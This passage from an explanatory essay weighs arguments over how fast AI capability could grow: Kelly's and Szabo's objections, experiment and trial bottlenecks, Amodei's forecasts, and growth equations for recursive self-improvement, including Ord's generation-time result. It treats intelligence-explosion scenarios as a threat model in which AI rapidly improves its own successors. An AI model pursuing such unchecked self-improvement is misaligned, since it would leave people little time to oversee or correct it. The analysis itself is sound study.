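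The chimpanzee comparison shows that a modest change in brains can have enormous consequences. Yudkowsky and Hanson agree on this but disagree about which change it was. The comparison can't settle that, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both of the proposed ways and there is only one case. It's also poor evidence about speed. People had brains of about the modern size for a very long time before they farmed, and growth rose sharply with farming and again with industry, when their brains had hardly changed. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains would influence him, so further research on brains could narrow the disagreement.

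The cultural explanation counts against a single brilliant AI that works everything out alone, but it doesn't necessarily make a takeoff less likely, as sceptics sometimes assume. A language model starts with a large share of what people have written down, and a company can give what one copy learns to all the others much faster than a parent can teach a child. If a slightly better way of sharing knowledge once changed the world, a far better one might do so again. This argument is weakest for knowledge that nobody has written down, which humans pick up by watching.

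Chimpanzees also couldn't copy what humans were doing. Hanson argued in his debate with Yudkowsky that a leader's advantage shrinks when information leaks to others. People faced with a superior AI could buy its services and learn from some of its inventions. That puts them in a better position than the chimpanzees, though how much better depends on who controls the AI.

### One quantity or many

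The argument so far has treated intelligence as something a mind has more or less of. In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly called this a myth. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and said zoologists have no measurement for ranking them. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly thinks every mind is a mixture of many abilities, so he finds the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

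Kelly also argues from engineering that designers always have to make trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each task worse than a machine built for that task. Two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He expects the same of artificial minds.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, has made a similar case from economics. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers have taken over human thinking one task at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each went through its own burst of exponential growth, but general intelligence did not. Szabo expects specialised machines to soundly outcompete any general one. One of his readers replied that the market also rewards generality, since Google would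 like to answer any question.

Hanson's view of intelligence is close to Szabo's. He told AI Impacts that most of the value in any toolkit, whether a company's or a school graduate's, comes from a great many specific tools, and he expects the same of minds. He suspects that people who disagree are thinking of someone like von Neumann and assuming he was better than others at five deep things rather than at a hundred thousand small ones.

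"Smarter" can be meaningful even though Kelly is right that there is no single scale. Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 4 for vision, and another scores 5 and 8. Which is smarter depends on how much weight you give each skill. But a third system that scores 9 and 8 equals or beats both of them on each skill, so it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. Defining superintelligence requires only this kind of comparison, made across practically all intellectual work. A collection of a hundred thousand small skills could meet the definition if nearly all of them improved enough.

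The trade-off argument is a better objection, because it gives a reason why different abilities wouldn't all improve in one machine. People can also test it. If Kelly and Szabo are right, a system built for conversation and code should do badly at a task as different as controlling a body.

### Language models with a body

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

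The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the next best, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra also succeeded in every episode with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. Those four tasks account for 40 of its successes. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

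Few people in 2017 would have expected a program that writes essays to walk a robot across a room. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the first GPT-6 Astra arrived in September with a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI demonstrated with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. People wondered whether it might also be good with robots, and a week later an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. This is some evidence that skills can improve together, although a viral demonstration is one that somebody picked because it worked.

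Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports on a simulated contest called RoboColiseum that compared general models with specialised robot software, a comparison Artificial Analysis didn't make. Four general models easily beat the specialised software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to the best specialised software at complex movements such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. So Szabo's prediction holds for complex movements but fails for the other two skills. People learn things like how to hold a pot by watching, and seldom write them down. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it perfectly when someone told it to hold the handles.

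General and specialised systems can also work together. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a version of Astra tidy a kitchen it had never seen, with a real humanoid, by calling on a library of ready-made movements. Szabo may be right that a specialised machine will always grip a carton better, but a general system that can call on that machine gets most of the benefit.

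### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind led the second test of generality, which used simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer and that at least one recent model had got wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

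The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered only 86% correctly on all sixteen tries. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. If its mistakes were random, its 97.8% accuracy on a single try would give it only about a 70% chance of answering correctly sixteen times in a row. It did much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, so giving it four tries instead of one raises its score by only a tenth of a point.

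These gaps do not measure performance against people. Individual people answered 91% of the questions in the final test correctly, after the researchers had removed any question that fewer than three in four people could solve. The researchers never asked the same person the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how often people would answer correctly sixteen times in a row.

The most useful finding for Kevin Kelly's argument is that people and models struggle with different things. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the hardest tasks for models. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Ranking these minds on one scale would mean ignoring most of what the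 test found.

However, the scores do rise together from one model to the next. The table gives the percentage of groups that two pairs of models got right sixteen times out of sixteen, from Kelly and colleagues' results:

| Kind of question | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 70.8 | 83.3 | 92.5 | 98.3 |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
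| Space and position | 33.4 | 74.3 | 84.0 | 90.1 |
| Vision | 30.5 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 90.2 |

In both pairs, the newer model is at least as good at all four skills, so it counts as better however one weighs them. GPT-6.2 Astra also equals or beats all 17 other models in every row. This may be because some general ability underlies all four skills, or because the developers worked on each skill separately.

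The difference would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, where AI has to improve all of its successors' abilities. One result from Kelly and colleagues favours the second explanation. When they let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon think for longer, its consistent score on one part of the bundle, mathematics and rules, rose from 55% to 98%, but its score on another, vision, rose only from 67% to 70%.

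How much it matters that an AI's skills are uneven depends on what "decisive" means. If intelligence has to be sufficient, an AI can do a job only as well as its weakest required skill allows, and in November 2026 no language model that Artificial Analysis tested could do the laundry. If intelligence only has to be the source of the other inputs, a few strong skills may be enough, because an AI that can earn money can pay someone to do the laundry.

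## Whether thinking can outrun experiment and labour

An AI that can earn money can hire people and buy equipment, but it can't buy the results of a five-year study before the study ends. Kevin Kelly based an objection to the Singularity on such delays in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He accepted that people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves, and thought it might well appear by 2045, but he didn't expect much to happen the next day.

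### From proteins to nanotechnology in a few days

Kelly quotes a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. An AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict the shape a new chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and a courier delivers the proteins two days later. Once somebody mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and builds more advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines on the scale of molecules.

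This is more specific than most accounts of the Singularity, since it lists the steps and gives times for most of them. But every step works the first time. If the AI needed fifty attempts, each based on the results of the last, the orders alone would take a hundred days.

Kelly thought that believers in the scenario confused intelligence with work. He called the belief that clever enough thinking will solve a problem "thinkism". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the published research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to produce them by experiment, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but researchers still have to check them against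 the real thing.

Kelly's objection is very strong against a transformation within days but much weaker against one that takes ten years, because he agreed that a super AI would speed up science. He hoped the speedup would be significant but didn't estimate its size.

### What a better thinker could save

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than they do now.

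On the first question, the essay lists inventions that came long after the things needed to make them. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until 1665. If people are that slow to combine what they already have, a better mind might make many discoveries without any new data.

The essay's other evidence is less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* cites this as a sign that scientific breakthroughs could need surprisingly little data. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered, and 20 bits are enough to pick one face from a million. Someone who had never seen a picture of him couldn't have learned his face from that portrait.

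On the second question, the essay suggests making experiments faster or smaller, running them side by side, and choosing them better. Robots in drug research can already test 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A physicist studying falling objects could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber thousands of times in the time one full-sized trial takes. The essay also supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That would answer most of Kelly's objection, but the essay gives no evidence for those numbers.

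When Kelly republished his essay, a reader replied that experimenting on a good enough model of the world is a kind of thinking. Kelly had already said that someone must check the model, and that this takes as long as the process it represents. That's true, but people can then use the checked model to answer many questions, as engineers do when they design a bridge from known physics. Doctors have no model of the human body that they trust as much.

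In the LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice*, one reader expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold back the rest, and noted that particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law.

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the same dispute on the website for their book. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that minds a thousand times faster wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster, but argues that a fast thinker would notice it was always waiting for results and look for ways to wait less. It could run many complicated tests at once and untangle the data afterwards, or skip the tests by building a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was true.

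The website's main historical example is the Human Genome Project. Planners expected it to take fifteen years, but it finished two years early because researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods. These methods got round the bottleneck, but they shortened the whole project by only about 13%. The much larger gain came over the next two decades, as the cost of sequencing a genome fell by several orders of magnitude.

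Einstein is a better example. In 1919 astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun, and the result fitted general relativity. According to the book's website, careful thinkers already knew the theory was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. Einstein's own work also supports this. In 1911 he predicted only about half the correct bending, and in 1915 he corrected the figure by completing the theory, before anyone had measured it. However, supersymmetry also struck many physicists as too elegant to be wrong, and the Large Hadron Collider has found no sign of it.

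### When four-fifths of the work is thinking

However fast an AI thinks, a project takes at least as long as the work the AI can't speed up. Suppose a team spends eight years of a ten-year project thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that could think infinitely fast but did the same experiments would finish in two years, which is five times faster.

Better thinking might also shorten the wait for experimental results. Suppose the two years consist of eight three-month experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, so that extra equipment wouldn't let the team run them in parallel. A team that chose its experiments better might need only four. With infinitely fast thought, the project would then take one year instead of ten.

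| Speed of thought | Waiting stays at 2 years | Waiting halved | Waiting cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 years | 9 years | 8.2 years |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
| Infinitely fast | 2 years | 1 year | 0.2 years |

When thinking happens at human speed, the time spent waiting for experiments and labour hardly matters. Once thinking is ten times faster, halving that wait saves more time than any further increase in speed. *Think Twice* is therefore right to concentrate on better experiments, and the speed of electronic circuits, which proponents of the Singularity often cite, matters much less than it seems.

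The answer also depends heavily on how the project divides its time. If the team thinks for two years and waits for eight, infinitely fast thought makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. Kelly suspected that thinking was a small part of science, while in the Singularity Institute's scenario it is almost all of engineering, but neither gave a measurement.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and how soon. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

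Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed, and the necessary data may not exist. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Laws and habits restrict what people can do, and physics makes some things impossible. He expected these limits to be severe at first and then ease as AI found ways around them. For example, it might develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

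Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guessed that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He rejected a Singularity lasting seconds or days because building hardware and running biological experiments take time, which is much the same reason Kelly gave.

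He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be a hundredfold acceleration, so he was assuming a minimum delay rather than a fixed maximum speed, because some experiments must follow others, however many run side by side.

The tenfold figure depends on Amodei's view of how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. Because the same few people often make these discoveries, he thinks they depend on skill more than on lengthy experiments. That is plausible, although successful scientists also get more money and better laboratories.

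He also argued that scientists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, which comes from a bacterial immune system. He wrote that people had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Part of that delay was a lack of insight, but in 1987 researchers had found only a strange repeated pattern in the DNA of one bacterium. Francisco Mojica and others later recognised it as part of an immune system by comparing such patterns with viral DNA, which they couldn't do until databases contained the matching sequences. Experiments confirmed the idea in 2007.

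Even if AI made major discoveries ten times faster, biology as a whole might not speed up tenfold. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress. If the other half continues separately at its old pace, overall progress becomes 5.5 times faster. If each advance requires a discovery and then an equally long period of ordinary work, overall progress becomes less than twice as fast. Amodei thinks nearly everything else follows from the major discoveries, but he doesn't say how quickly.

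In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complained that Amodei gave no reason why AI would stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. Another pointed to a footnote where Amodei says he expects AI to keep improving AI, but expects this to matter less than people imagine because the other limits will remain. This is consistent with his argument, but he doesn't estimate how much a far superior mind could loosen those limits.

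### Estimates for particular technologies

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies the same gap in the wider debate, where people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build particular technologies. It proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating assumptions about how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would need to build it.

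This method doesn't require foreseeing a superintelligence's ideas. If a billion AI workers at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Failure by the human-level workers wouldn't show that smarter ones would also fail. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such an estimate, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

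Yudkowsky and Soares make a detailed case on their website that nanotechnology is possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points out that algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. Relatively weak forces hold most proteins in shape, so engineers might eventually build something much stronger.

None of this shows how long the work would take. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world could fit into a speck of dust 1/200 of an inch wide. He was right about what physics allowed, but more than sixty years later, the memory card that the website uses for comparison holds only 1/57 as much as the speck could, even though its storage element is wider. The website treats timing as a separate question, and expects physical tests to do little to slow a superintelligence that thinks at least 10,000 times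 faster than people. But in the ten-year project above, a mind that fast would finish only about a month sooner than one that thinks 100 times faster than people. The website's expectation therefore has to depend on how many tests the AI can avoid.

### Proteins and proofs

The first achievement in the Singularity Institute's scenario has largely happened without a superintelligence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had collected since 1971. Determining a single structure could take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

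AlphaFold supports both Kelly and his opponents. It depended on fifty years of experiments, and decades of attempts to calculate protein shapes from physics had worked much less well. But DeepMind then used it to predict more than a thousand structures for every one in the experimental data. In the scenario, nanotechnology arrives a few days after protein folding is solved, but folding was only one of the obstacles. A superintelligence might still overcome the others faster than people have.

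AI can also design new proteins. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports an August 2026 test in which Claude designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target and can form the basis of a drug. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked. A specialist has traditionally needed weeks or months for each target.

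At a 22% success rate, a laboratory that tests 13 designs has a better than 95% chance that at least one works. If only one design in a thousand worked, it would have to test about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that designs succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful, since Claude failed completely against one target. Still, *Think Twice* predicted this kind of reduction in testing, and the laboratory can test all 13 designs at the same time. But a protein that binds to its target in a laboratory may still be useless or dangerous in a patient.

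Automated laboratories can speed up experiments, but someone still has to interpret the results, and better thinking can be more useful there than faster robots. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined its data and argued that it had misread many of the measurements and hadn't made anything new.

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells or patients. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude settled a question that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it a day after its release. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that, four days after that release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two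 very large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the true answer to be 2.

These proofs are the best evidence that thinking can go very far on its own. They show that Kelly's limit applies only where an answer depends on new facts about the world, but they don't refute him, since his examples were cells, fusion and particles. The exponent describes how the work grows as the grids get larger, not how long any particular calculation takes. To find out whether the new method is useful on real chips, someone has to program it and time it.

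### Trials and promises

In medicine, much of the waiting comes after the design. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of eleven months. Better thinking might have taken years off the decades of earlier research behind the design.

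Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the effect. Standard sample-size calculations support him. Suppose half of all patients recover on the existing treatment. To show reliably that a new drug raises this to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group, but only about 40 if the drug raises it to 80%. An AI that found much better drugs could therefore make trials much smaller. But it would still have to wait five years to find out how many patients survive that long. Amodei admits that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within a decade, people might not know it yet.

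Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but researchers will need a larger and longer trial to learn whether the drug extends patients' lives.

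AI has also sped up the desk work. Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) reports one example. If document review held up a ten-year drug programme for one year, an 89% cut would bring the drug to patients about eleven months sooner. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company has also set up a biology laboratory, so it evidently doesn't expect to find treatments by computer alone.

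Amodei's public forecasts have become bolder. In 2024 he counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within the next five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). He said this after Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet, reports that his forecast depends on people applying AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

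In November he went further, saying in a video for investors in Anthropic's share sale that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Drug company executives object that AI can't bypass lengthy development, trials and approvals (Shrivastav, *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*).

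The executives' objection implies a deadline, though it doesn't prove Lauterbach right. If trials and approval take seven years, a cure that patients can use by late 2036 has to enter trials by late 2029. Amodei's own essay gives another reason for doubt. He noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year. A hundred years at that rate would reduce them by 87%, so even a century of progress in a decade would leave about one death in eight. The 95% reduction he thought possible would take about 148 years at that rate. He also expected better treatments than the trend implies, but he wrote that cancer was likely to be the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely.

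### The economy

If a shortage of intelligence were the main limit on the economy, cheap AI should have raised output noticeably by now. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effect of the stock market boom is included. Those gains came from spending on AI and rising share prices, not from ideas AI had produced. Furman described the signs of productivity gains as "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

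These figures fit Kelly's view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that most firms don't use AI yet. Only a quarter of American businesses do, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026. As Max More argued in 1998, institutions are slow, and their slowness could hide a large effect for years. Economists could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and much of their work involves little waiting for physical processes. If output per worker rose sharply in those industries but hardly moved in drug development, even after drug companies had adopted AI just as widely, experiments and trials would be the more likely cause of the difference.

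## The feedback loop written as equations

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much each improvement to an AI helps with the next one. In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Hanson described the simplest version of this problem, in which an engineer's task is to make itself 1% smarter. He wrote that some people assume that intelligence multiplies productivity and that the task never gets harder. On those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity within a finite time.

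Hanson gave no figures, but suppose the first step takes a month and makes the engineer 1.01 times as fast. If the steps are equally hard, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and infinitely many steps take 101 months in total. If each step is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every step takes a month and the engineer's intelligence grows exponentially, at 1% a month. If each step is 2% harder, the steps keep getting longer and growth is roughly linear.

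After 101 months, the engineer whose task never gets harder is infinitely intelligent. The one whose task gets 1% harder each time is 2.7 times as intelligent as at the start, and the one whose task gets 2% harder is only twice as intelligent. All of them are in the same feedback loop, which, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "supplies no growth law by itself".

Hanson expected the task to get harder. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and eventually more schooling adds little. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

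Hanson also warned against confusing a higher level of output with faster growth. If an economy growing at 3% a year gets a single 10% boost from faster-thinking machines, it moves about three years ahead of where it would have been, then continues growing at 3%. He accepted that growth might speed up as economies get larger, but this would have been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect more than the acceleration already visible in history.

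### The growth equation

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the returns to cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. The paper proposes that each side write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some of the curves out, and it sketches three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself might gain 3 units. If it reinvests them, it has 1,003 units to spend, which bring the gain to 3.001.
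- In an "intelligence combustion", a view that Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and economic growth gradually speeds up.
- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI quickly reinvests its gains in better software and more hardware, and soon grows far faster than anything run by people.

Most later models use an equation that can produce something like each of these:

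dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses the returns to cognitive reinvestment. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the AI improves, and if r is above 1, it rises.

The table starts with a capability of 1 and sets k at 1 per year.

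| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 years | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three curves are too close for a rough measurement of capability to distinguish them. By the fourth year, the highest value is more than 160 times the lowest. Estimating r before the curves diverge widely would require either very precise measurements of capability or a method that doesn't rely on the curve.

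Hanson's engineer fits the same equation, with r equal to 2 when the task stays equally hard, 1 when each step gets 1% harder, and almost 0 when each step gets 2% harder. His warning about one-time gains applies if r is 1, because a sudden boost to A then leaves the percentage growth rate unchanged. If r is above 1, the same boost raises the growth rate permanently, and the next improvement comes sooner.

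### Where the exponent comes from

Economists didn't devise the exponent with AI in mind. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces new technology, which Ord writes as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two parameters describe different ways research yields less than expected.

The parameter λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.6. The parameter β (beta) describes ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of the previous percentage rate. The falling research productivity that Thorstad cites is evidence that β is well above zero in several industries.

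With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall. AI changes this because the researchers can be software. If A is the efficiency of that software and C is the computing power that runs it, the supply of research labour is C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

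dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7, then r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 and 0.8 when β is 0.9. So growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty of the problems.

This version assumes that AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, in which the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step can prevent an explosion even if all the others are strong. Suppose that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms makes an AI 0.8% more capable, and that a 1% gain in the AI's capability speeds up research on algorithms by 0.9%. The loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If β is 0.6, existing knowledge contributes another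 0.4, and the total of 1.12 is enough for growth to accelerate. If AI becomes only half as useful to researchers, the total falls to 0.76 and growth slows.

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, the ratio is about 1.6, and if effort triples too, it is 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

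These estimates depend on figures that nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that range from 2.5-fold, for the main stage of training large models, to tenfold, for the whole process. They also list estimates that staff at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of chips 3.3-fold. The ratio ranges from about 0.8 to 3.3, depending on which figures one combines. Their rough calibration, based on reported speed-ups inside AI companies, suggests the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

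### Generation time

In the growth equation, any r above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. Ord's 2026 paper shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

To see why, we can divide the growth of capability toward infinity into tiny rises. Each rise takes a time equal to its size divided by the rate of growth at that level. If these times add up to a finite total, the curve reaches a finite-time singularity when that time has passed. With r = 1.2 and the other values in the table, the total is five years. But if capability grows at a rate of A × log A, the total is infinite. Capability then eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date.

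Ord thinks growth of this form is plausible. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, each one's productivity might grow in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form because it avoids an infinite result, which he found hard to explain in a finite world. The exception is still very narrow, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would end this kind of growth.

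Ord's more important result comes from dropping the assumption that improvement is continuous. Improvement comes in generations, because somebody, or the AI itself, has to design, train and deploy each successor before the next round can benefit from it. If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date, however large the improvements are.

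Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the one before and takes three months to build. Capability then grows 16-fold in a year and about a millionfold in five years, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

Now suppose that the first generation takes three months and each one after that takes half as long as the last. All the generations together take six months, at which point capability reaches infinity. This would happen even if each generation added a fixed amount of capability instead of doubling it. But the tenth generation would have to take about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds, including training and testing.

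The fixed steps also slow growth in the table's fastest-growing column, r = 1.2. If an AI with this r improves only once every three months, each time by a quarter of the yearly gain the equation gives at its current level, its capability after five years is about 2,400 instead of infinite. Its growth is still faster than exponential, since the gain per generation rises from 25% to more than 100%.

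Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires generation times that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, and gains that add up without limit. If the times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and there is no singularity however large the gains are.

Real generation times differ greatly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, and notes that software has the shortest delays and new chip factories the longest. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can improve an existing model without training a new one. An AI can rewrite the code that organises its own work in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same.

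He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. If each generation is 10% more capable, and the generation time falls from three months to a week but no further, capability grows at 46% a year at first, then faster as the generations shorten, and finally 142-fold a year. Growth stays exponential until the AI nears some limit on capability, and then levels off. Capability and its growth rate remain finite throughout, but people would have very little time to react.

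### Computing power as a bottleneck

The derivation of r assumed that AI researchers need only enough chips to run on. They also need chips to test their ideas, because they often can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a loop in which research labour grows as the software improves, while the computing power for experiments stays constant. Whether such a loop can accelerate depends on how well more research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

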